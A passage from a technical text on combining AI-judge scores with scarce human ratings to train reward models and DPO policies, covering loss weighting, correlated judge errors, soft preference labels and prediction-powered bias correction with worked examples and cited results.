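Suppose the judge in the running example has an error variance of 0.4 on half the responses and 2.0 on the other half, which averages to the 1.2 used so far. The human weight for one rating should be 0.33 on the easier half and 0.71 on the harder half. Using 0.6 throughout gives an average error variance of 0.48, compared with 0.42 with separate weights.

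A stronger reason to vary loss weights is that the judge's labels can outweigh the human ratings on tasks where the judge can't tell good responses from bad. The calibration map for such a task is nearly flat, so every response gets about the same target. Each target is reasonable on its own, but thousands of them would teach the model that the responses are about equally good, despite the few human ratings that show otherwise. The judge's labels on such a task should get a loss weight at or near zero.

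Splitting the anchors by task makes each estimate less certain. With 50 anchors for a task, a residual variance of 2.0 has a standard error of 0.4. Pulling each task's estimate partway towards the overall estimate, as with rater severity, helps prevent weights that mostly reflect chance.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) uses a separate judge weight for each pair of models under comparison. In simulations, the average weight approached one for a perfect judge and zero for an uninformative one. Reliability can also guide where to collect new human ratings. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) shows that a study is more efficient if it collects more human ratings for the types of item on which judge scores predict them poorly.

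### Log-odds weights for several judges

With several judges, the team also has to weight them against one another. For judges that pick the better of two responses, the weights follow from Bayes' rule. Suppose judge k is right with probability p_k, the judges err independently, and A and B are equally likely to be better. A vote for A is then p_k/(1 − p_k) times as likely if A is better as it is if B is better. Multiplying these ratios over all votes gives the odds that A is better, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

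log-odds that A is better = Σ ± log(p_k / (1 − p_k))

with a plus for each vote for A and a minus for each vote for B. Accuracies of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 give weights of 2.20, 0.85, 0.41 and 0, so one judge with an accuracy of 0.9 outweighs five with 0.6. A judge with an accuracy of 0.3 gets −0.85, which turns its vote for A into evidence for B.

The formula breaks down if the team estimates p_k from a few labels, because a judge that was right ten times out of ten would get an infinite weight. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) uses log((c + 1)/(n − c + 1)) for a judge that was right on c of n labelled pairs, which gives this judge a weight of 2.40.

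Li argues that teams should keep weak judges and learn how much to trust them. If each judge's accuracy is known, adding another judge can't make the best available probabilities worse, because a useless judge gets a weight of zero. Li tested this on four benchmarks by comparing full panels of 38 to 174 judges with the three, five or ten most accurate judges. After recalibration of the combined probabilities, the full panel had the lower log loss, a penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability, in 11 of 12 comparisons.

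These comparisons only weakly support keeping every judge. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 response pairs with objectively correct answers, recalibration raised accuracy from 74% to 99.9%, though it used only the panel's combined probability. This is probably because the data coded the correct response the same way in every pair, so the recalibration could learn to give that answer regardless of the votes.

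The results before recalibration favour a small panel. On JudgeBench, a majority vote of all 38 judges was right 70.4% of the time. Log-odds weighting raised this to 73.9%, and log-odds weighting of only the best three judges reached 80.3%. The full panel was also badly overconfident, with a log loss of 1.23, when assigning a 50% probability to every pair would have given 0.69. Judges that repeat one another's mistakes would produce this pattern, because the formula counts each repetition as new evidence.

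Li also reports null results from weighting individual comparisons in six preference datasets, including MT-Bench, PRISM and UltraFeedback. The weights were based on signs of reliability, such as the rater's English proficiency, the number of reviews or likely fatigue. On four datasets the best sign changed the log loss by 0.0002 or less, and on the other two the weighting made it worse. In Huang and colleagues' DPO experiment, weighting pairs without first improving their labels also barely helped. Weighting preference data by general characteristics of the rater or the session is therefore unlikely to help much.

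### Why nine judges can be worth two

Kohli (2026) measured how much judges duplicate one another in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families labelled 3,000 items from three datasets, in two of which the task was to say whether one sentence follows from another. Each item had labels from 100 people, whose majority view served as the correct answer. For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors and put the average φ into a formula from survey sampling:

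effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

On the main dataset, the correlation between judges, φ, was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the equivalent above 1/0.391, or about 2.6 independent votes. Independent judges with the same individual accuracies would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote. The panel reached 72.0%, and its best member reached 71.8%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent.

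Reweighting the judges recovered little of the loss. Weighting them by accuracy raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2%, and Dawid–Skene lowered it to 70.7%. Across four datasets, the best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. On RewardBench, one of the four and a set of preference pairs with known answers, the panel was worth 1.99 independent votes and scored 92.7%, while its best judge scored 95.5%.

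Judges from different companies still made correlated errors. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies, with Claude and Gemini the most correlated, and a panel of the best judge from each family was worth only 1.93 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason in writing first made their errors more alike. Human annotators duplicated one another less, and Kohli estimates that ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, assuming the annotators are interchangeable.

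Duplication like this would change the blend weights considerably. Suppose the team in the running example averages nine judges, each with an error variance of 1.2, and their errors have a correlation of 0.391. The average has an error variance of 1.2/2.18 = 0.55, so one human rating should get a weight of 0.41. If the team assumed the errors were independent, it would calculate a variance of 1.2/9 = 0.13 and give the human rating a weight of only 0.14. For a human rating of 2 and a panel average of 4.0, the blended target would then be 3.7 instead of 3.2. The team can avoid this problem by treating the panel's average as one judge, fitting a single calibration map to it and measuring its error on the anchors, because that error already includes the errors the judges share.

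Weights are more useful when some judges are much worse than others. In *AGORA*, Ahn (2026) estimates each judge's reliability without human labels, using a model related to the Rasch model that gives each judge its own thresholds and sensitivity to quality. For five judges scoring SummEval summaries, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.521 for a plain average, 0.541 with inverse-variance weights and 0.556 with AGORA. When Ahn added as many as eight random-scoring judges to other panels, the plain average fell from 0.536 to 0.436, while AGORA stayed between 0.543 and 0.562. On a more even panel of 14 judges, AGORA's advantage was only 0.005. Like Dawid–Skene, the method can rate judges as reliable because they share a bias.

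Asking judges different questions may reduce duplication more than using different models. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) gave each of ten judges its own rubric, such as truthfulness or conciseness. The best single judge explained 35% of the variance in preference scores, the plain average of all ten explained 50%, and a small neural network trained to combine them explained 58%. However, the preference scores came from a language model playing 14 characters, not from people. The learned combination held up fairly well when the training labels included random noise from 30% of the simulated raters, but did much worse when raters consistently scored too high or too low or avoided the ends of the scale.

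With few human labels, simple methods of combining judges' outputs are usually safer. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* compares them with tables that hold a separate estimate for every combination of outputs. Seven judges that each give a yes or a no produce 128 combinations, and a small anchor set will lack many of them. Across four benchmarks and five label budgets, the simple methods had lower squared error in 16 of 20 cases, and the difference was statistically significant in 11 of those. The tables did better on artificial data in which the right answer depended on a particular interaction among six judges, once there were enough labels to cover the combinations.

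### Letting people set the order and the model set the distances

Averaging assumes that a human rating has a meaningful level. If people compare responses more reliably than they rate them, the team can take only the order from people and the distances from the model. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*. Their method has two stages:

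1. Combine people's pairwise comparisons into one ranking. The probability that rater u prefers item i to item j is F(γ_u(s_i − s_j)), where s is an item's hidden score, F turns the difference into a probability, and γ_u is the rater's consistency. Fitting s and γ together gives careless raters less influence.
2. Find the scores closest to the model's, in squared distance, that never decrease along this ranking. This is isotonic regression with the roles reversed. In the calibration map the judge supplies the order and people supply the values.

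Suppose people rank four responses A, B, C and D from worst to best, and the calibrated judge scores for those responses are 2.0, 3.5, 3.0 and 4.5. The judge scores B above C, which contradicts the human ranking, so the method replaces both scores with their average, giving 2.0, 3.25, 3.25 and 4.5. If the human ranking is correct, the adjusted scores can't be further overall from the true scores than the judge's were, because the true scores also follow the ranking and the method chooses the nearest set of scores that does.

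Xie and colleagues tested the method on 490 documents of known reading level, for which 624 people had made 12,728 comparisons. With one of their ranking methods, the mean squared error was 8.7 for the human scores alone, 29.0 for a deliberately imperfect model and 8.1 for the combination. But with a plain Bradley–Terry model, which treats all raters as equally consistent, the human scores alone had a lower error than the combination, 7.8 against 8.1. On a task of counting dots in 30 images, people's rankings worked better than their numerical estimates.

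The method treats the ranking as certain, so mistakes in the ranking affect its results. When the researchers reversed some of the human judgments, accuracy declined gradually up to about 400 reversals and collapsed beyond about 500. Averaging is less sensitive to errors, since one bad rating shifts only one target, and by a limited amount.

The method is also of limited use in the running example, because it can adjust only items that people have compared, and 99% of the team's responses have no human label. It can't correct judge scores that are too high or too low on average, because adjusting them leaves their mean unchanged. The team would still have to calibrate them first. Xie and colleagues leave AI judges to future work, and their model scores came from a trained predictor and an image-processing program. The method can't correct biases that the judge shares with the raters, because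 the human ranking would have the same biases.

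## Turning blended scores into a training loss

Every response now has a target in stars, an error variance and a loss weight. The team can train a reward model by regression on the targets, or it can turn pairs of targets into soft preference labels and fit those.

### The two losses

Let r be the reward the model gives a response, t the response's target and w its loss weight. Regression minimizes the sum, over all responses, of

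w(r − t)²

The rewards come out in stars, so a reward of 4.2 has the same meaning for every prompt.

Pairwise training needs a probability p that response B is better than response A. With Δr = r_B − r_A, it minimizes

−w[p log σ(Δr) + (1 − p) log σ(−Δr)]

where w is now the weight of the pair. Lee and colleagues used this loss, without weights, for their AI labels. If p is 1, it is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, which keeps falling as the gap between the rewards grows. If p is 0.75, the loss is 0.69 at a gap of 0, falls to 0.56 at a gap of 1.1, and is back up to 0.80 at a gap of 3. Its slope is w(σ(Δr) − p), so each pair pushes the gap towards the value at which the model's own probability equals p.

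DPO needs both responses in a pair to answer the same prompt so that the prompt-dependent term in its reward formula cancels. A separate reward model has no such restriction, and star targets can be compared across prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) reports better reward models from cross-prompt comparisons than from same-prompt ones, though it used another reward model in place of human judgment. Cross-prompt pairs also risk teaching the model which prompts tend to get high ratings.

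### From a star gap to a probability

In the running example, response A has a blended target of 2.8 stars with a variance of 0.48. Response B answers the same prompt and has only a calibrated judge score, 4.0, with a variance of 1.2. If the errors are normal and independent, the error in the 1.2-star gap has a variance of 1.68. The probability that B is truly better, meaning that people would rate it higher on average, is

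Φ(1.2 / √1.68) = Φ(0.93) = 0.82

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability that one randomly chosen rater would score B higher is lower, because each rating adds noise with a variance of 0.8:

Φ(1.2 / √(1.68 + 0.8 + 0.8)) = Φ(0.66) = 0.75

Both probabilities follow a model of comparative judgment that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927, but they change differently as evidence accumulates. If the team knew both averages exactly and they still differed by 1.2 stars, the first probability would be 1, while the second would be only 0.83 because raters would still disagree.

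The first probability suits decisions about the responses themselves, such as which of the two to keep as an example for the policy to imitate. The second suits Bradley–Terry training because that model predicts individual choices, and labels based on it can be mixed with real human comparisons. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) formally require a pair's labels to equal, on average, the share of people who prefer B. The loss is linear in p, so a label of 0.75 has the same expected loss as votes that favor B three times out of four, but with less noise. Labelling the pair 0.82 would teach the model a reward gap of 1.5 instead of 1.1.

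Liu and colleagues also measured how much finer labels improve accuracy. They took probabilities from a strong reward model and trained smaller ones on yes-or-no labels drawn from them, on three or five levels, or on the probabilities themselves. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, accuracy on RewardBench was 76.7% with yes-or-no labels, 80.2% with three levels, 81.0% with five levels, and 81.9% with probabilities. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the total gain from yes-or-no labels to probabilities was half a percentage point.

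The one-rater calculation treats star ratings as continuous. With whole stars, a rater would score B higher about 65% of the time, A higher 17% of the time, and both the same 18% of the time. Splitting the ties evenly gives 0.74, so the approximation is good here. It would be worse for responses whose ratings are mostly 5.

### Counting uncertainty twice

A large variance already moves the label p towards 0.5, so a team that also lowers the pair's loss weight because of that variance counts the same uncertainty twice. When the two rewards are equal, a hard label pulls on the reward gap with a strength of 0.5, and a label of 0.75 pulls with a strength of 0.25. Multiplying the loss by a confidence weight of 2p − 1 halves the pull of the 0.75 label to 0.125 and cuts the pull of a 0.6 label from 0.1 to 0.02.

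The extra weighting also makes the model overconfident. Suppose it cannot distinguish two equally common kinds of pair, one with labels of 0.9 and the other with labels of 0.6. It should predict the average, 0.75, for both, but with confidence weights of 0.8 and 0.2, it would predict 0.84.

In regression, the variance has to go into the weight w, because the target can't represent it. In pairwise training, the variance belongs in the target probability p, and w should account for what p leaves out, mainly the risk that a bias shared by 100,000 judge labels will dominate training. The pair of A and B should get roughly the weight of a judge label, since B's score comes from the judge alone. Pairs of judge-only responses should get more weight if both responses are very long, because the judge overrates both and the errors largely cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. The loss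 itself needs a correction to remove the bias from the remaining pairs.

Another consistent choice is to keep hard labels and express all the uncertainty through each pair's weight. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a weak language model labels the pairs. A pair's weight is near 0 when the weak model scores the two responses alike and near 1 when the scores are far apart. Training on these pairs teaches a model which response is preferred but sets no finite target for the gap between the two responses' scores, so the trained model's probabilities will not be calibrated.

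Calibrated probabilities matter less when the team trains a policy directly. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) argues that fitting soft labels accurately and producing good responses are different goals. In a toy problem with 100 possible actions, DPO with soft labels fit the training data so closely that the policy's most likely action was a low-reward one that was common in the data. The paper's alternative multiplies the reward gap inside the loss by 2p − 1, so pairs with p near 0.5 hardly move the policy. With labels simulated by a language model, this loss outperformed soft-label DPO, especially when most labels indicated only moderate confidence, so a team using DPO has reason to try both losses.

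### Ties from flat stretches

The isotonic map is flat from 5 to 7, so two judge-only responses with scores of 5 and 7 get p = 0.5. This target favors neither response, but the pair still affects training because the loss pushes their rewards together. If people do prefer the 7s, each such pair counteracts the pairs that reflect that preference.

Ties can help when the samples really are equally good. *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for video generation, points out that training only on wins and losses keeps widening the gaps between rewards, which can create reward spikes that the policy later exploits. It adds a loss term that pulls the rewards of equally good samples closer together.

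In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues varied the share of ties among 32,768 training pairs. The main benefit of including ties was less overconfidence. Without ties, their two models had log losses of 1.04 and 6.48 against the reference probabilities, worse than the 0.69 they would have had by always answering 50%. With 25% ties, the losses fell to 0.33 and 0.60. RewardBench accuracy changed little and in no clear direction as ties rose to 75%, then fell below 50% when every pair was a tie.

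The team should therefore keep ties that rest on several human ratings and drop those that come only from a flat stretch. It could also use centered isotonic regression, which mapped scores of 5 and 7 to 2.7 and 3.5 stars. The one-rater probability for that pair is Φ(0.8/√4.0) = 0.66.

### When the target reveals its source

Calibrated judge scores vary less than human ratings, so an extreme target is more likely than a typical one to have come from a person. Suppose both average 3.5 stars and the calibrated scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. If individual human ratings differ from the calibrated scores with a variance of 2.0, the ratings have a standard deviation of √(0.25 + 2.0) = 1.5. Under a normal approximation, 25% of human targets lie above 4.5, compared with 2% of judge-only targets. If people supplied 1% of all targets, they supplied about 10% of those above 4.5.

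This does harm if the reward model can distinguish the responses people rated from the rest. If people rated mostly medical answers, excellent medical answers would have targets near 5 and equally good coding answers would have targets nearer 4, so the model would learn to score the coding answers lower.

Quantile matching would also be wrong here, because the human ratings are the ones with too much spread. Under these assumptions, true quality has a variance of 0.25 + 1.2 = 1.45. A response with a single 5-star rating therefore has an expected quality of 3.5 + (1.45/2.25) × 1.5 = 4.47 stars, slightly less than a judge-only response with a target of 4.5. A training pair that used the raw numbers, 5 and 4.5, would clearly favor the human-rated response.

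It is better to run the judge on the human-only items too, which takes about 1,000 extra scores, and blend its scores with the human ratings. Every target is then the expected quality given what the team knows. The blended targets still have a standard deviation of about 1.0 because a human rating adds information, so it is also worth having people rate a random mix of topics.

Pairwise training hides differences in certainty in another way. As Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, a Bradley–Terry model can represent a soft label only by shrinking the reward gap. A and B, whose scores differ by 1.2 stars, get a label of 0.75. Two responses with ten human ratings each would get the same label if their scores differed by about 0.9 stars, so the model would learn the same reward difference from both pairs.

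Fang and colleagues instead have the model predict a mean and a standard deviation for each response. Comparisons alone cannot determine these, since doubling all the means and standard deviations leaves the preference probabilities unchanged. Two rough labels per response, one for whether it clears a low threshold and one for whether it clears a high threshold, fix the scale. A team with star ratings already has such labels. For example, if a response is worth more than 3 stars to 84% of people and more than 4 to 50%, its mean is 4 and its standard deviation is 1. The method improved reward models on four datasets with divided preferences.

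### Ratings against comparisons

Researchers needed ratings and preferences for the same responses to compare regression fairly with Bradley–Terry training. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) provided both in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a dataset they released in October 2024. Annotators rated each response for helpfulness on a five-point scale, then said which of two responses was slightly better, better or much better. The team trained versions of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on these annotations.

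| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Bradley–Terry, direction only | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, larger reward gap required for stronger preferences | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, loss multiplied by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Regression, then strength-weighted Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |
| The same, with pairs derived from the ratings | 92.9 |

Regression and the best Bradley–Terry model did about equally well. With 2,985 test items, the standard error is roughly half a point, and the researchers used the same benchmark to choose among saved versions of each model, so the smaller differences mean little.

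The last two rows matter most for a team that plans to build pairs from star ratings. Adding real comparisons after regression raised the score by 0.7 points, while adding pairs derived from the ratings did not change it. The comparisons contained new information, since annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. The difference was larger in DPO, where the starting model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 38.1% to 40.4% with real comparisons and fell to 32.6% with derived pairs. Wang and colleagues did not try soft labels on the derived pairs, which might have reduced the drop.

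The regression model's outputs mostly stayed on the rating scale. The final Bradley–Terry model's rewards ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 and could be compared only between responses to the same prompt. Regression is therefore better for filtering data by an absolute standard, such as keeping everything above 4 stars.

### What followed

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which describes a larger dataset, again leaves pairs with an average preference of zero out of reward-model training. But it no longer relies on RewardBench, where top models scored above 95% and the formatting of some math answers revealed which was correct.

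In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object that developers set the margins, weights and probabilities in these losses by hand. They instead fit an ordinal regression, which learns from the data how large a reward gap corresponds to "slightly better" or "much better". These are average RewardBench scores, in percent, for three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

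| Dataset and base model | Margin | Strength-weighted | Soft labels | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | 84.3 |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 74.9 | 80.0 | 69.4 | 77.9 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8 | 78.1 | 80.7 | 76.8 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 72.7 | 75.6 | 69.9 | 74.9 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | 76.4 |

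The ordinal model came first in three of the six settings, and soft labels came last in four. Those soft labels used hand-set probabilities, such as 0.95 for the strongest preference and 0.65 for the weakest, whereas the ones that did well for Liu and colleagues matched the reference probabilities by construction. Soft labels are probably only as good as their probabilities, so it makes sense to compute those probabilities from measured variances and check them against some real comparisons.

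If gap sizes are not comparable between tasks or judges, the team can use only how the gaps rank within each group. *ResponseRank* (2025) ranks comparisons by strength in this way, and treats a comparison without strength information as an ordinary Bradley–Terry pair.

To train a reward model, the team in the running example is better off starting with regression on the blended targets. Converting the targets to pairs adds no information, and regression can also use responses that can't be paired with another. If the team can pay for more human labels, direct comparisons of responses with similar targets would add new information. If the team trains the policy with DPO, it needs the soft preference labels.

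### Are judges better at comparing than at scoring?

*From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) uses public sample data from Landesberg and Narayan's project to argue that a judge whose scores are poor measurements might still be good at telling which response is better. The judge was GPT-4.1-nano and the reference scores came from GPT-5, so the results describe agreement between two models, not agreement with people.

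Across 480 responses, the judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.39 with the reference scores. Sood then formed all 111,400 pairs of responses with different reference scores. When the judge's scores for a pair also differed, they ranked the two responses in the same order as the reference scores 73.6% of the time.

These figures are closer than they look. The judge gave 61% of the responses the same score, 0.85 out of 1, and the 73.6% agreement excludes every pair it scored equally. Counting each tie as half right lowers agreement to 64.1%. If both sets of scores were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.39, about 63% of pairs would agree in direction. The pairs therefore add little information beyond the scores, and most of them compare responses to different prompts.

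A smaller test compared responses to the same prompt, as most preference training does. The judge gave both responses the same score in 23 of 49 pairs and was right on 22 of the other 26, or 84.6%. But 18 of those 26 pairs involved a model set up to be unhelpful, and the judge got all 18 right. It was right on only four of the remaining eight. The difference between two judge scores seems to reliably show which response is better when the gap in quality is obvious, but this sample is too small to tell whether that holds for closer pairs.

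## Correcting the bias that weighting leaves

Giving judge scores a lower loss weight reduces the judge's bias in the trained model but doesn't remove it. The team can instead measure the bias on items that have both human and judge labels, and subtract it. Survey statisticians have long used this idea to combine a small, careful sample with readily available information about a whole population. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues extended it to predictions from any machine-learning model in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023).

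### A corrected win rate

Suppose the team in the running example wants to know how often people prefer its new policy's responses to the starting model's. The judge compares 10,000 pairs of responses and prefers the new policy's response in 62% of them. For another 200 pairs, drawn at random from the same source, the team collects both a judge label and a human label.

| | People prefer the new policy | People prefer the starting model |
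|---|---|---|
| Judge picks the new policy | 94 | 28 |
| Judge picks the starting model | 12 | 66 |

On these 200 pairs, the judge picks the new policy 61% of the time and people pick it 53% of the time. The judge therefore overrates the new policy by 8 points, and the corrected win rate is 62 − 8 = 54%.

If f is the judge's choice and Y the human one, each coded as 1 for the new policy and 0 for the starting model, the standard error is

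√(var(f − Y)/n + var(f)/N) = √(0.194/200 + 0.236/10,000) = 0.031

That is 3.1 points, compared with 3.5 for the 200 human labels alone. About 250 human labels would give the same precision, so the 10,000 judge labels help only as much as about 50 extra human labels would.

The gain is small because the judge often disagrees with people, in both directions. With only 20 disagreements, 18 one way and 2 the other, the bias would still be 8 points, but the standard error would fall to 2.2. A large bias is easy to subtract if it is consistent. If the judge disagreed with people on more than about a quarter of the pairs, the corrected estimate would be less precise than the human labels alone.

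The correction removes the bias on average, however poor the judge is, but only if the doubly labelled pairs are a random sample of all the pairs. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the predictions must not depend on the labels used to check them. The team therefore has to use the held-out calibrated judge scores from its folds, because an isotonic map's average error is zero on the anchors it was fitted to.

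Some evaluation platforms use earlier votes to choose which models to compare next, so their human labels aren't a simple random sample. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* weights each vote by the inverse of the probability that its pair of models was chosen. It also proves that, unless the judge is perfect, the platform must keep choosing some pairs at random.

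### Relying less on a poor judge

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, add a tuning factor λ that sets how much the estimate relies on the judge:

estimate = mean human label + λ × (mean judge label on the 10,000 pairs − mean judge label on the 200)

With λ = 1 this is the correction above, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The expression in brackets is zero on average, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even with a biased judge, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) also notes. The most precise choice is

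λ = cov(Y, f) / ((1 + n/N) · var(f))

In the example, λ is 0.147/(1.02 × 0.236) = 0.61. The estimate becomes 53 + 0.61 × 1 = 53.6%, with a standard error of 2.8 points, and the judge labels now add as much precision as about 110 extra human labels would. For a judge that chose at random, λ would be close to zero.

*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that PPI++ intervals are guaranteed to improve on those from human labels alone only in large samples, although the PPI++ paper describes them as always improving. The guarantee fails in small samples because the team has to estimate λ from the same few human labels. For normally distributed data, the tuned estimate is better only if the correlation between judge and human labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human labels. This threshold is 0.07 for 200 labels and 0.24 for 20. The judge in the example has a correlation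 of 0.60, so the tuned estimate passes this rough test.

Using the same labels to set λ and to compute the estimate also biases the estimate slightly and makes the reported standard error too small. The remedy is to set λ on one half of the labels, apply it to the other half, then swap the halves and average the two results. This raises the thresholds to 0.10 and 0.35.

More judge labels would hardly help. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the variance of any unbiased correction of this kind is at least S/n, where S is the variance in the human labels that the judge labels can't predict. In the example, S is about 0.16, so the standard error can't fall below √(0.16/200), or 2.8 points, even with unlimited judge labels.

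To get below that limit without more human labels, the team has to accept some bias. Frankel and colleagues subtract only a share a of the measured bias. If the true bias is B, the best share is

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

If the true bias B is 8 points, a is 0.89 and the typical error falls only to 2.7 points, whereas if B is 1 point, a is 0.11 and the error falls much further, to about 1 point. But the team doesn't know B. Its estimate of the bias from 200 pairs has a standard error of 3.1 points, so it can't reliably distinguish a bias of 1 point from a bias of 4.

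### Debiased DPO

A training loss is also an average over examples, so the same subtraction works there. Xia and colleagues applied it to DPO in February 2026. Write ℓ(z) for a pair's DPO loss under the human label z, and ℓ(ẑ) for its loss under the judge label ẑ. Debiased DPO minimizes

(1/N) Σ ℓ(ẑ) − (1/n) Σ w · [ℓ(ẑ) − ℓ(z)]

where the first sum is over the N judge-labelled pairs and the second over the n doubly labelled ones. The first part is ordinary DPO on the judge labels. The second estimates how much the judge's errors distort that loss.

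Correcting the loss can remove biases that a correction to the overall average would miss. In the running example, the calibration map has already brought the judge's average error close to zero, but very long responses may still get 0.9 stars too many. Training a reward model by regression with a corrected loss can account for the judge's larger errors on these responses. However, only about 20 of the 200 anchors are that long, so with the measured variance of 2.0, the correction for long responses has a standard error of √(2.0/20), or 0.32 stars.

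The factor w, a density ratio, allows for human-labelled responses that come from a different source. For a pair A and B it is

w = [q_J(A)/q_H(A)] · [q_J(B)/q_H(B)]

where q_J(A) is the probability that the model behind the judge-labelled data would write A, and q_H(A) is the same for the source of the human-labelled data. Human-labelled pairs that resemble the judge-labelled data therefore count more. If both sets come from the same model, w is always 1. Otherwise it can become extreme. If q_J gives each token (a word or part of one) a probability 1% higher than q_H does, a pair of 300-token responses gets a weight of 1.01⁶⁰⁰, or about 390.

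Xia and colleagues bound how far the trained policy's average reward can fall short of the best possible policy's. The shortfall is at most of the order of

(1/(βε)) · [√(v/N) + √(vν/n) + √ν · ‖ŵ − w‖]

Here v measures how flexible the policy is, ν is the rate at which the judge and people disagree, and ‖ŵ − w‖ is the error in the estimated density ratios. The three terms come from limited judge labels, limited human labels, and imperfect weights. A judge that agrees more with people reduces the last two terms. With ν = 0.2, n = 200 and N = 10,000, the human-label term is about three times the judge-label term, so more human labels would again help most.

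The bound shows how the error scales but not how large it is. It requires that every response have a probability of at least ε under the starting model. A 100-token response whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so 1/ε is at least about 10³⁰.

### Results with flipped labels and with a weak judge

Xia and colleagues compared debiased DPO with ordinary DPO on the same mixture of labels and with DPO on only true labels. In the sentiment task, a small model continued film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier compared its text with the starting model's. In the other tasks, a model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote summaries or replies, and a language model compared them with reference responses. The table gives win rates in percent. Higher temperatures mean more random output.

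| Task | Starting model | Mixed labels, ordinary DPO | Mixed labels, debiased DPO | All true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | – | 83.9 | 93.3 | 96.1 |
| Summaries, temperature 0.1 | 47.8 | 65.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 |
| Summaries, temperature 1.0 | 30.2 | 45.5 | 63.9 | 62.1 |
| Dialogue, temperature 0.1 | 44.0 | 55.3 | 67.1 | 68.0 |
| Dialogue, temperature 0.7 | 49.5 | 59.0 | 68.7 | 68.5 |
| Dialogue with a weak judge, temperature 0.1 | 48.3 | 72.3 | 79.1 | 83.7 |
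| Dialogue with a weak judge, temperature 0.7 | 50.7 | 74.5 | 79.8 | 84.5 |

These gains are large, but the "AI labels" in the first five rows did not come from an AI judge. The researchers made them by flipping 40% of the true labels at random, then added the true labels for 20% of the pairs. Random flips add noise, not the systematic bias that the method is meant to correct. If 90% of people prefer A, 58% of the labels still favor A after the flips, so a large enough set of them would show which response is better.

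The flipped labels also have a correlation of only about 0.2 with the true labels, so the best λ would be about 0.2 at most, while debiased DPO in effect uses 1. When estimating a win rate near 50%, a full correction with such labels would have at least 1.6 times the variance of using the human labels alone. Xia and colleagues did not report a policy trained only on the 20% of pairs with true labels. Their results therefore show that the correction is better than treating all labels as equally reliable, but not that the flipped labels improved the policy.

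In the sentiment task, the "true" labels also came from a model, GPT-4o-mini, though the first four rows for summaries and dialogue use human annotations. The doubly labelled pairs were a random sample of the full set, so w was 1 and the experiments did not test the density ratio.

The two weak-judge rows are more realistic. A model with 1.7 billion parameters acted as the judge, and one with 30 billion stood in for human raters and also evaluated the results. The two models agreed on 62% of pairs. The correction closed 60% and 53% of the gap between ordinary DPO and training on all true labels, compared with at least 90% for summaries and dialogue with flipped labels.

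Frankel and colleagues include the missing comparison with human labels alone. They trained the final layer of a reward model on a preference dataset in which 5% of pairs kept their original labels. Other reward models labelled the rest, and their errors were concentrated on particular styles of response, such as long or heavily formatted ones. The table gives percentage accuracy on held-out pairs.

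| Agreement of the AI labels with the original ones | Original labels only | Mixed labels | Unbiased correction with tuned λ | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66 | 71 | 72 | 76 |
| 74% | 66 | 68 | 71 | 78 |
| 66% | 66 | 64 | 70 | 73 |
| 50% | 66 | 55 | 66 | 71 |

The unbiased correction behaves as the theory predicts. It improves on the original labels by 4 to 6 points when the AI labels are informative, and makes no difference when they agree only at chance level. Simple mixing does serious harm when agreement is at chance level.

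ABC-Align's own results are better but harder to explain. It gains 5 points even when the AI labels come from an untrained model and agree with the original labels only half the time. In theory, it should fall back on the original labels in that case. Some of its advantage must come from something other than the information in the AI labels, and the extra term may be helping by keeping the reward model from overfitting.

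### A loss with no minimum

The corrected loss has a weakness that the win-rate estimate doesn't share. Let m be the policy's margin for A over B, so that σ(m) is its implied probability that A is better. The loss is −log σ(m) if the label is A and −log σ(−m) if it is B. When the judge and the person agree, the correction for the pair is zero. When the judge picks A and the person picks B, it is

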